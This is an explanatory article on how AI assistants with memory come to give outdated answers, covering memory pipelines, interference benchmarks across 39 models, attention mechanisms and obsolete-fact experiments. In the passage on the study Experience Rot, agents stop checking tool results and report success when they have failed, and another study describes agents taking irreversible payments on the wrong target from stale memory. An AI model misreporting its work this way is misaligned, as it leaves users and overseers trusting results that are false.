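# Outdated information and overconfidence in AI assistants with memory

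## How assistants remember, and how a memory goes out of date

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants can save information from one conversation and use it in later ones. Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that her sister lives in Leeds, and the assistant saves this. In June the sister moves to York. In October the woman asks for a Saturday train to her sister's, and the assistant recommends the 9:15 to Leeds. The reply is fluent and specific, and the train exists, but it goes to the wrong city. The assistant has relied on a stale memory, which is a saved statement that was true or seemed justified when it was written but no longer is.

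### Where an answer comes from

The language model that writes the assistant's replies can draw on three sources. The first is built-in knowledge, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights (the numerical values that training adjusts). Built-in knowledge includes the fact that Leeds and York are English cities with railway stations. It excludes events after the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. The second source is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the woman's question and the rest of the current conversation. The third is the memory store, which holds saved notes, facts or transcripts outside the weights. The sister's address appears in neither the training data nor the October question, so it can only come from the store.

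AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a guide for software developers, explains that a model can use a saved fact only when the application fetches it and places it in the model's input. The store may be far larger than any single input can hold, so some program has to choose which items to include. When the model writes its answer, the chosen memory is a line of text in the context like any other.

Memory also differs from looking up documents and from reading more text at once, two techniques that people often confuse with it. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with both. A memory system must also decide what to store, when to change it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. A product can have a good search engine and a very large context window and still do all of that badly.

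### The path of a saved memory

Researchers divide the path in slightly different places. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into writing, managing and reading, while *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separates extraction, updating, retrieval and answering. The sister's address passes through the same steps either way.

**Extraction or consolidation.** After the March conversation, the system picks out what looks worth keeping (extraction) or rewrites the conversation as shorter notes or stand-alone facts (consolidation). It may skip the sister altogether, or keep "has a sister" and drop the city. It may also change the meaning. If the woman had said that her sister was choosing between Leeds and Bradford, a careless summary could record that the sister lives in Bradford. AI Engineer describes a user who discussed Thailand and Turkey as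 alternative holidays and went only to Thailand, but whose profile recorded trips to both. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user's new fascination with parrots made him reconsider his old dislike of them, but the saved fact is that he dislikes parrots. The system may also generalize too far. AAIF's *Agent memory*, another guide for developers, warns that choosing Python for one prototype does not establish a permanent preference for the language.

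**Storage.** Saved facts have to coexist with later ones. If the woman mentions the move in June, the system should replace the Leeds note or at least mark it as old, and it may instead file York beside Leeds and leave both standing. It may also alter the wrong entry. Mao and colleagues show a small model, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, overwriting a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking; the 8-billion-parameter version left the car alone. Missed updates seem to be much more common than botched ones. Chen and colleagues ran six memory systems through long conversations with 20 simulated users, and the share of required updates that each system made correctly ranged from 5% to 62%. Wrong edits accounted for about 1% at most. The rest were omissions, often because the system had never extracted the older fact and so had no entry to update. (The best score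 belongs to MemOS, which comes from the same company as several of the researchers.)

When the user asks in October about a train to their sister's, the system retrieves a few entries from its memory store and places them in the context. Many systems search by similarity of meaning. "Train to my sister's" is very similar to "sister lives in Leeds", but may be less similar to a June exchange about removal vans in York. The search can therefore return the old entry and miss the newer one, or return another relative's address.

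**Use in an answer.** The model may have both cities in its context and still pick Leeds. It can also go wrong without such a conflict, as in another of Chen and colleagues' examples, where a user reports a promotion to Senior Researcher and the system, when asked for her current job title, answers "Lead Research Scientist".

A wrong final answer does not show which step caused it. Mao and colleagues point out that the extracted facts look well formed, the decisions to add or overwrite are permissible, and the answers read fluently, so a failure at any step goes unnoticed.

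### Four failures that look alike

For the woman asking about trains there are at least four different reasons why the assistant might lack her sister's correct address.

| Failure | What happened | What the store can supply | Typical reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsaved | The March conversation left no note | Nothing | "Where does your sister live?" |
| Forgotten | The system saved the address, then lost it in a rewrite or cannot find it | Nothing | "Where does your sister live?" |
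| Stale | The system saved Leeds, and the sister moved | "Sister lives in Leeds" | A train to Leeds |
| Fabricated | The system saved something that was never true | "Sister lives in Bradford" | A train to Bradford |

An outsider cannot tell an unsaved fact from a forgotten one, and AI Engineer cautions that a failed lookup does not prove that the system saved nothing. Stale and fabricated memories are just as hard to tell apart, though they need different fixes. More careful extraction would have prevented the Bradford note but would not have helped with Leeds, where the extraction was perfect. *EA-Graph* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, describes how an item can be complete, well summarised and correctly retrieved, and still be false because its subject has changed.

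*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines staleness as a property of a pair, the content of the memory and the current record of the matter. The note "Sister lives in Leeds" reads the same in July as it did in May, even if she has moved in between, so no reader can tell from the note alone that it has expired.

Forgetting tends to show as a gap because, without a note, the model has nothing specific to repeat. It can ask, admit ignorance or say something general. With a stale note, the model has a precise, relevant, well-formed statement, which is all it needs for a fluent answer. Forgetting can also go unnoticed, however. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) found that as similar entries piled up in a store, a model whose search had missed the right one rarely said so and increasingly gave a value belonging to somebody else. The prompt asked for a bare value,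 which discouraged the model from declining, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary conversation.

Keeping everything does not solve the whole problem. Zhu and colleagues also tested this, using gpt-6-luna and timelines of 50 simulated sessions in which some facts stayed fixed and others changed. A store that kept the raw history lost none of the fixed facts, but for 54% of the changed ones the assistant gave an old value even though a newer, incompatible one existed. When the model instead kept rewriting its memory within a size limit, 97% of the sampled facts were gone by the end, but the assistant gave an old value for only 4% of the changed ones. This is because a full archive holds both Leeds and York, and old versions compete with the current one for the few results a search can return, while a short note has room for only one address.

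The comparison makes the forgetful memory look somewhat better than it is, because the scoring counts a fact as stale only when the answer gives another version, and a memory that has lost a fact entirely has no old version to give. The trade-off is also not inevitable. When gpt-6-luna managed its own notes more freely, it lost 9% of the facts and gave superseded values for 6% of the changed ones. With the same design, the older gpt-4o-mini lost 76% and gave superseded values for 50%. A model that keeps notes well can apparently reduce both failures at once, but they are still separate failures. Researchers have also tested this by asking 39 models for the first and the latest value of the same item.

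### Two kinds of staleness

It makes a large difference whether the store mentions York at all. Suppose the woman had asked the assistant in June to find a removal firm for her sister's move. The store would then contain the correction, and the October mistake would mean that the assistant had failed to update the old note, retrieve the new one, or prefer the new one to the old. Better use of the store can fix all of these failures.

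Now suppose she never mentioned the move. No search, ranking or tidying can recover York from a store that does not contain it, and the only remedies are to ask her or to check some live source. (There is a middle ground, where a user's remarks imply a change without stating it.)

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, study unannounced changes, which they call silent drift. Most existing methods for maintaining a memory wait for a trigger, such as a new document or a correction from the user, and here no trigger arrives. In their example, a user asks an agent (an assistant that can also take actions with software tools) to repay a friend for dinner and supplies a phone number. The agent looks up the number, pays the friend and saves the recipient's details. Some sessions later, the number belongs to another person. When asked to pay the friend again, the agent skips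 the lookup, uses its saved details and pays the wrong person. Ren and Zhang argue that this is neither a hallucination nor a retrieval error, because the note accurately records what the agent once saw and matches the request perfectly.

In their simulated apps, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory succeeded on 83% of tasks before such changes and 18% after. It also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, while an agent with no memory took one. When an assistant only answers from an outdated memory, the woman has a chance to notice that the train goes to the wrong city, but when it acts on that memory, it buys the ticket before she can catch the mistake.

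Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, found a similar drop with a different design. They gave a small model 26 true notes about a simulated world, then closed paths and changed prices without telling it. On steps that depended on the notes, the agent succeeded 85.8% of the time when the notes were still true and 6.3% when they were out of date. Wu and colleagues call the problem "staleness, not ignorance". In both studies the researchers chose which facts would change and when, so the results show the effect of a change but not how often real users' facts change without the assistant being told.

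### Wording, numbers and actions

The assistant's train recommendation didn't include "probably" or "if she still lives there". Whether that counts as overconfidence depends on what confidence means. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence. An assistant can become less calibrated just because time passes. If it was rightly 95% sure in March that she lived in Leeds and is still 95% sure in October, it has probably become overconfident, even though neither the note nor the model has changed.

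An assistant can also decline to answer or say that the available information is insufficient, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to partial abstention, in which the model expresses doubt but still guesses. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, does not count a direct answer without sufficient caveats as abstention. The Leeds recommendation fails that standard, whereas asking "My note from March has your sister in Leeds, is she still there?" would at least fall on the survey's spectrum.

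Confident wording, a stated probability and willingness to act are three different measurements, and they can differ. Users mostly see the wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having people score hedged phrases from 0 to 100, since few users ask an assistant for a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared wording with other signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that the model assigns internally to the possible answers were the best calibrated, followed by hedged wording. The percentages that models stated when asked were the worst calibrated, so an assistant's "90% sure" is a rather poor guide to how likely its answer is to be correct.

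A model's stated confidence tracks correctness only loosely. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later had them choose between showing the answer to a user and withholding it. The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), found that stated confidence and internal probability each help to predict whether a model abstains, so the two are partly separate signals.

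A model's willingness to act can differ from both. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. On a set of very hard exam questions, with penalties that called for at least 91% confidence, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and its decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. This is somewhat at odds with Kumaran's result. It may be that models are more likely to give the answers they state more confidence in, but that a higher penalty does little to change how confident they must be to answer. The two experiments also used different models and prompts.

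These were all question-and-answer tests without a memory store. *Experience Rot* (2026) examines how an agent's willingness changes once it has a history. After using a tool successfully, agents stopped checking its results. When the tool then changed without notice, they failed but reported success, and where the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience.

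## Recalling the first value and the latest value: a test of 39 models

An assistant that has both Leeds and York in its context can still pick the wrong one. Psychologists have studied this kind of interference in people for more than a century and distinguish two types. In proactive interference, older information makes newer information harder to recall, as when the assistant answers "Leeds" after the move. In retroactive interference, newer information makes older information harder to recall, as when the assistant can name York but not the city where the sister used to live.

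### Forty-six keys with changing values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychological experiment on proactive interference and ran it on about 35 language models. The model reads a long stream of entries, each pairing a key (a category such as "landform") with a value (a member of that category). The same keys keep coming back with new values, and each new value replaces the one before. At the end, the model has to give the current value of every key. The full test has 46 keys, with between 3 and 400 values for each. Wang and Sun illustrate it with three keys and four values:

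| Key | First value | Next | Next | Latest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual art | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover | plunger | ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine | plain | valley | dune |

The stream shuffles the rows together, so the model reads Braque, then hook remover, then Pollock, then moraine, and so on. The correct answers are seascape, hammer and dune. The model has little to search for, because the prompt names the keys and the answer is always the last value each key received.

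Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowers a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 10 values to 20 or from 100 to 200. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key, although at the highest loads models also gave values that had never appeared. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. The size of a model's context window made no significant difference.

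Longer streams also contain more text, which alone could have caused the decline. To test this, Wang and Sun kept the stream at a fixed length and varied only how many of the 46 keys the question asked about. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly 100% correctly when asked about two keys and less than 5% when asked about all 46, so text length was not the main problem. The headline figures therefore come from an unusually demanding question, since users normally ask about one or two facts at a time.

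Telling the models to ignore the old values helped little. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction, after most of the outdated values, to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, it improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. The remaining errors clustered just before the instruction, so it may have drawn the models towards some of the values it was meant to cancel. They also asked models to work out where the answer would be before giving it. The models correctly said it would be at the end, but were no better at retrieving it.

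One trick did work fairly well. Wang and Sun inserted a fake exchange in which the user asks for all the current values, the assistant gives some, and the user then starts a new list. With this exchange added, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the trick works by making the model disregard everything before the new list, and a real assistant that did this would lose many facts that are still true.

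### The same sequence, two questions

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest values, so we can't tell from their results whether models have trouble with the latest value in particular or with any value in a crowded list. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested this by asking two questions about identical sequences. One asked for the first value that each key received (Braque, in the example above) and the other for the latest (seascape). Since the text is the same for both questions, its length and content can't explain a difference in accuracy.

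The test covered 54 models and produced complete results for 39. It used 46 categories and 3, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 300 assignments per key, with a new random sequence for each session. With three assignments per key, the models averaged about 94% on both first and latest values. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values.

Accuracy on first values was still 96% at 50 assignments, then dropped to 73% at 100 and 46% at 200. Accuracy on latest values was much more erratic at high loads. With 200 or more assignments, a session tended to score either above 85% or below 5%. The average at 300 was 3%, so very few sessions there can have scored above 85%.

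To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj gave each one two scores, one for recalling first values and one for recalling latest values. Each score is the area under the model's accuracy curve, with the number of assignments on a logarithmic scale. A model that made no mistakes would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by 69.5 points on average.

(This is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Here the weights never change, and the whole sequence is still in the context when the model answers.)

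### What the wrong answers were

Chattaraj and Raj sorted wrong answers from all 54 models into types of error. Of these answers, 5,409 were about first values and 9,753 were about latest values. The table gives the share of each type.

| Type of error | First value | Latest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
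| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The most common error on latest values is a same-key intrusion, in which the model gives another value of the right key. Every other value is outdated on these questions, so 56% of the errors are superseded facts presented as current. Another 42.5% are missing answers. Missing answers are the most common error on first values, but same-key intrusions still make up 46%. Because the two error profiles mostly overlap, Chattaraj and Raj seem to overstate the difference when they call them qualitatively different, with models passively failing to retrieve first values and actively intruding old values in place of the latest.

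A missing answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, because a session covers dozens of categories and a model may leave some out of a long list.

Models very rarely invented a value in answer to either question. Checking whether an answer appears somewhere in the saved material would catch almost none of their errors, because the outdated value appears there too.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that over 97% of the wrong retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty. They used a language model to look for explicit refusals, which it found in 8.6% of the missing answers about latest values and in none of those about first values. That comes to about 360 refusals among 15,162 errors, or a little over 2%, which is probably where the 97% comes from. If so, the figure covers both kinds of question and counts every blank as an error without a warning, even though a user who gets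 no answer knows that something is missing. It would also overlook milder signs of doubt, such as "probably".

The experiment doesn't measure calibration, because nobody asked the models how sure they were. Tests like this also give models little room to express doubt. Wang and Sun's prompt, for example, specifies the sentence the model must use to report each value. The 97% figure does support the claim that models seldom volunteered that they might be wrong, even when they were wrong most of the time.

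### Does remembering more mean being more up to date?

If both questions relied on one general capacity for memory, models that did well on one should do well on the other. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.21, so a model's first-value score accounts for about 4% of the variation in its latest-value score. With 39 models, the estimated correlation is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (-0.11 to 0.49) includes a moderate relationship.

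The first-value question resembles a test of forgetting, and the latest-value question resembles a test of staleness. The weak correlation therefore suggests that how well an assistant recalls old details is a poor predictor of whether it will use the current ones. Someone who picked an assistant for its excellent recall of past conversations could still get answers based on outdated details.

Chattaraj and Raj's other argument for two separate abilities is that model size (the number of parameters, or weights) explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in latest-value scores, which was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun did find a size effect on latest values. In their regression on 30 models, size and context length together explained 26% of the variation, and only size mattered.

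Chattaraj and Raj attribute the disagreement to their more varied set of models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each word. But the paper's size estimates look poor, which could be a simpler explanation. Companies don't publish the sizes of most commercial models, and the paper lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although their names suggest different sizes and GPT-5-nano has by far the worst latest-value score of the three. In the Llama 3.2 family, whose sizes are public, latest-value scores climb steadily from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 87.1 at 90 billion. The pattern is less consistent in Llama 3.1, which scores 57.1 at 8 billion, 87.1 at 70 billion and 57.2 at 405 billion. Size probably helps with latest values, but less reliably than with first values.

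The averages also hide very large differences between models:

| Model | First-value score | Latest-value score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 139.6 | 131.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, ties for the best first-value score but ranks 35th on latest values. The six models that Chattaraj and Raj class as reasoning models average about 55 on latest values, compared with about 91 for the other 33. Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost equally on first and latest values, and the seven Claude models take the top seven places on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj call resistance to proactive interference an architectural property, but all 39 models are transformers (the standard design for language models), so such a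 consistent gap between companies suggests that training also matters a good deal.

Individual scores may not be fully reliable. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, even though its listed accuracy at 300 assignments is 38% and o1's is 100%. Five models have a first-value score of exactly 162.5.

### Newer models and harder tasks

All 39 models date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones with a question closer to what a user might ask. Their prompts contain 384 short exchanges about topics such as meeting rooms and delivery routes. One record receives 256 old values and then its current one, and the model has to report only that record's current value. GPT-4o, an older model, got 3 or 4 of 36 prompts right, depending on the output settings, and nearly all its errors were old values. It got all 36 right when the earlier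 updates belonged to a different record, so neither the length of the prompt nor the number of updates in it caused the errors.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly with the 256 old values in place, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. GPT-5 had scored only 99.2 out of 188 on Chattaraj and Raj's latest-value questions. The two tests differ in several ways, including how much reasoning the model could do, but asking for one value rather than dozens probably explains much of the difference.

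Guo and colleagues also built a task that recent models often fail. A log describes 2,048 operations that move parcels among 16 slots, and the model has to say which parcel ends up in a given slot. Some of the operations don't count because they were cancelled or only simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. In another nine cases, Opus ran out of space before it answered. Both models were right every time when they received the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

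Guo and colleagues' view that these failures are the same problem in a more complex form is doubtful. They point out that all 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier, but with so few slots and so many moves, practically every parcel will have passed through every slot. In one example, Opus traced the parcel correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one, which looks more like a slip in a long calculation than interference from an outdated value.

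In a more lifelike test, models booked venues or scheduled sessions after the requirements had changed repeatedly. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave the best possible answer in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other outputs were unusable or incomplete, and no readable answer relied on an outdated requirement.

### Why an old value can win

When a model gives an old value, it may have lost track of the current one, or it may still have it and fail to select it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, to identify the current value from 21 candidates. On prompts where the model had answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82%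 in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the current value was usually still present in the model's internal activity, although a probe can't show that the model was using it.

The selection happens at least partly through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text when it produces the next word. Each earlier position gets a score, and the model converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose there are k old values with equal scores, and the current value's score is higher by d. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues analyse, the current value's share of the attention is then

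share = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−d))

With a lead of d = 3, the current value gets 95% of the attention against one old value, 67% against ten and 6% against 299. Its score stays the same, but its share falls as the number of old values grows. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the curve is close to a straight line in the middle, which is roughly the shape of Wang and Sun's results. Real models have many layers, and the formula leaves out most of that structure.

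Guo and colleagues then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, without retraining the model. In five small models, this increased accuracy by 45 to 79 percentage points and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. This is good evidence that attention can determine which value a model gives, but weaker evidence that attention causes the errors in every model. In Qwen, old values received clearly more attention on failures than on correct answers (a difference of 19 percentage points), but in Llama the difference was about one point and could have been due to chance.

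Adjusting the attention is limited as a remedy because a separate program must first work out which value is current. A memory system with that information could often leave the old values out of the context instead. Guo and colleagues also tried restating the current value before the question, which worked better than adjusting the attention in the Qwen and Mistral models but worse in Llama and Gemma. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes a model that learns to suppress superseded entries by itself, but has so far tested it only on a toy network of 793,000 parameters.

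None of this explains why models recall first values better than latest ones, since a first value competes with just as many other values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has a built-in advantage because every later position can attend to it, while late text has few positions after it. They describe this explanation as post hoc and untested.

The evidence on which old values models return by mistake doesn't fit it very well either. With three assignments per key, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers about the latest value came mostly from the beginning of the list. Guo and colleagues, also using three assignments per key, found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B, where all 54 old-value errors were the more recent of the two old values. If the woman's sister had moved from Hull to Leeds and then to York, the more likely wrong answer would be Hull by the first result and Leeds by the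 second. Wang and Sun, in a 2026 version of their paper, describe a shift from recent old values to the earliest ones as the number of updates grows.

### The comparison with people

People usually show the reverse pattern. In the classic experiments on learning word pairs, new material disrupts memory for old material more than old disrupts new. Chattaraj and Raj note that this result depends on the procedure and that long practice with the old material can reverse it. People's memory for the latest item also levels off as older items accumulate, whereas the models kept getting worse. On the dataset page for their task, *PI-LLM Bench* (by giantfish-fly), Wang and Sun put human accuracy above 99%.

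*M3Eval* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same test, using pairs of similar videos shown one after the other. As expected, people did better on the later video, answering 95% of questions correctly compared with 75% for the earlier one. The models showed no consistent pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64% on the later video and 55% on the earlier, and GPT-5.4 scored 44% and 40%, but four of the nine systems did better on the earlier video. The samples were small (the percentages fit 55 questions, so GPT-5.4's gap is two answers), and a second video doesn't replace the first the way a new address replaces an old one. Still, these models don't seem to have a general advantage with whatever came first.

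The analogy with human memory is also loose, because a person in a memory experiment has to answer after the material is taken away, while the model still has the full text in its context.

### From 300 updates to one change of address

Nobody moves house 300 times. The part of Chattaraj and Raj's data that most resembles an ordinary user's history is the lowest level, three assignments per key, where the average model got about 94% right on both questions while keeping track of 46 keys. The large gap between first and latest values appears only at loads that few personal facts will ever reach. (Other experiments have examined whether a single old fact beside its correction is enough to mislead a model.)

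Small models can start to fail after far fewer updates. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, tested three of them on short prompts about one person's mood, occupation, favourite colour or favourite animal, asking only for the latest value. Phi-3.5-mini was right 62% of the time after eight values and Mistral-7B 44% after sixteen. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 96% or above up to 32 values and fell to 81% at 64. Compressing the models to four bits per weight, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware, lowered accuracy by another 7 to 13 percentage points at these numbers of values. A user's mood can change eight times in a week, so an assistant built on a small compressed model could plausibly have this problem. So could an agent that reads long logs of stock levels or delivery times, where hundreds of updates to one item are normal.

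In other respects the artificial test is easier than real use. The current value is always in the context, whereas an assistant's search may miss it. The test also names the key and asks explicitly for the latest value. A woman asking for a train to her sister's does neither, so the model has to infer that it needs an address and that the address may have changed. Real use can also be easier than the test, because a good memory system can date its notes and pass on only a few, leaving fewer old values for the model to confuse with the current one. The full archive in Zhu and colleagues' simulation is closer to what an assistant works with, but search contributed to the failures there.

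These experiments therefore don't measure how often a deployed assistant will give an outdated answer, and Guo and colleagues state this limit about their own tests. The experiments do show that a model can still answer incorrectly when the current fact is in its context, and that the wrong answer is often a real value from the user's past, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

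## An old fact retrieved beside its correction

The sister's move leaves only two addresses to find, and a decent search may well return both. Several experiments have tested whether one old fact is enough to mislead a model that has also been given the correction.

### Numbered statements that replace each other

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces a set of memory tests called MemoryAgentBench. One of its tasks, FactConsolidation, gives the model a long list of numbered statements and the rule that a higher number means a newer fact. Some statements contradict earlier ones. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais wrote the play, but the prompt tells the model to answer from the list and ignore the real world,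 so the correct answer in the task is Kyd.

The contradictions come from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs true facts with false rewrites, and the true fact always comes first. The lists run from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Single-hop questions need one fact, such as who wrote *Figaro*. Multi-hop questions, such as where a certain person's spouse died, need several facts, any of which may have changed.

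On the longest list, GPT-5-mini answered 78% of single-hop and 28% of multi-hop questions correctly. Mem0 and Zep, two dedicated memory systems that used the older GPT-4o-mini, answered 18% and 7% of single-hop questions correctly. These scores don't show whether a system failed to find the newer statement or the model had it and answered with the older one.

A scoring method can also leave out the second problem. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) measured whether the correct value appeared among the top ten search results. Two of its systems scored 100 out of 100 on single-hop questions this way, on lists of both 6,000 and 32,000 tokens. But the old value can also be among the ten results, and the systems never have to choose between it and the correct one.

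### More retrieved text, fewer correct answers

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, separated finding the newer statement from using it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 single-hop questions about a list of 455 statements. The list contained one older, conflicting statement for 74 of the questions and no conflict for the other 26. For each question, a keyword search picked the best-matching statements up to a limit of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and the model read them in numerical order.

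| Budget | Statements (average) | All questions correct | With an older version | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 26% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20% | 96% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16% | 92% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12% | 88% |

The search found the newest statement for all 100 questions at every budget, so a missing update can't explain the decline. It also found the older version every time there was one, even at 64 tokens, so the larger budgets only added more text around an existing conflict. The model got 14 questions right with 64 tokens but wrong with 512, and only one wrong with 64 but right with 512.

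Poikarayil and colleagues say the decline was mostly in the questions with an older version. Those questions did account for more of the net loss (ten answers, against three), but there were many more of them, and the two groups fell by similar amounts, 13.5 and 11.5 percentage points. The first row is more striking, because the model got three quarters of the conflicting cases wrong even with only about four statements to read, including the correct one.

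A second run on a list of 2,310 statements fits their reading better. Accuracy fell from 69% with 64 tokens to 58% with 512. On questions with an older version it fell from 56% to 35%, while on the rest it stayed above 90%. All 18 of the answers lost at the larger budget changed to the old value. (The two runs used different questions and settings, so the higher scores don't mean that a longer list helps.)

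### Swapping in one obsolete statement

Questions about facts with an older version might just be harder than the others. To rule this out, Poikarayil and colleagues asked each of the 74 conflicting questions twice, with four statements each time. In one condition, the model received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both conditions used the same question, amount of text and instructions, including the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones.

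| Model | Newest + three unrelated | Newest + obsolete + two unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (74 of 74) | 44.6% (33 of 74) |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% (74 of 74) | 87.8% (65 of 74) |

Neither model answered any question better when the obsolete statement was present. By the benchmark's scoring, all 50 answers that became wrong (41 from one model and nine from the other) gave the obsolete value. For instance, both models changed their answer from Kyd to Beaumarchais. A single old fact can therefore mislead a model even when its correction is beside it, although it usually did not mislead the larger, newer model.

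The unrelated statements shared no meaningful words with the question, so without the obsolete statement, the model had only one relevant sentence to read. A statement about who wrote some other play might also have lowered accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that an obsolete fact does more harm than an irrelevant one, but not that it does more harm than a merely similar one.

The wording of the prompt also affected whether the model expressed doubt. An earlier prompt encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With both versions of the fact present, it replied "UNKNOWN" to 38 of the 74 questions, gave the old value for 27 and gave the new value for nine. The final prompt asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and the model never abstained. Some of the apparent confidence therefore came from the instructions, but allowing the model to abstain did not help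 it pick the right version of the fact.

(Even with these errors, memory was useful here. Qwen2.5-7B answered 19 of the 100 questions correctly with no statements at all and 37 with the full list. In TEPA, a test with facts that reverse, memory can do worse than no memory.)

### Is the old value winning because it is old?

In nearly all these pairs, the obsolete statement is true in the real world and the update is false. For example, one update changes the capital of Australia from Canberra to Oderzo, and another moves Germany to Africa. A model that answers "Canberra" may be favouring the older statement or what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't establish age alone as the cause.

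Their preliminary experiments suggest that familiarity matters a good deal. Using the prompt that encouraged "UNKNOWN", they gave Qwen2.5-7B only the newest statement. It answered 25 of the 26 questions whose facts had not changed, but only 28 of the 74 whose facts had, and replied "UNKNOWN" to the other 46. There was no old statement to cause confusion, so the most likely reason is that the updates sounded false.

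Qwen2.5-7B coped well with up to 32 values in Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's prompts about one person's mood or favourite colour, but here a single old value lowered its score to 45%. The prompts differ in other ways, but the comparison also suggests that built-in knowledge contributes to the errors, since it can't favour one mood over another for an invented person.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. With the final prompt, the same model accepted all 74 strange updates when the old statement was absent. The model seems to answer with the familiar value mainly when that value also appears in the context.

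A counterbalanced test would separate the two causes. It would keep the same pairs but reverse the order in half of them, so that the false statement comes first and the true one replaces it:

| Order of the statements | Correct answer | Answer if the model favours older statements | Answer if the model favours familiar facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaumarchais, then Kyd | Kyd | Beaumarchais (wrong) | Beaumarchais (wrong) |
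| Kyd, then Beaumarchais | Beaumarchais | Kyd (wrong) | Beaumarchais (right) |

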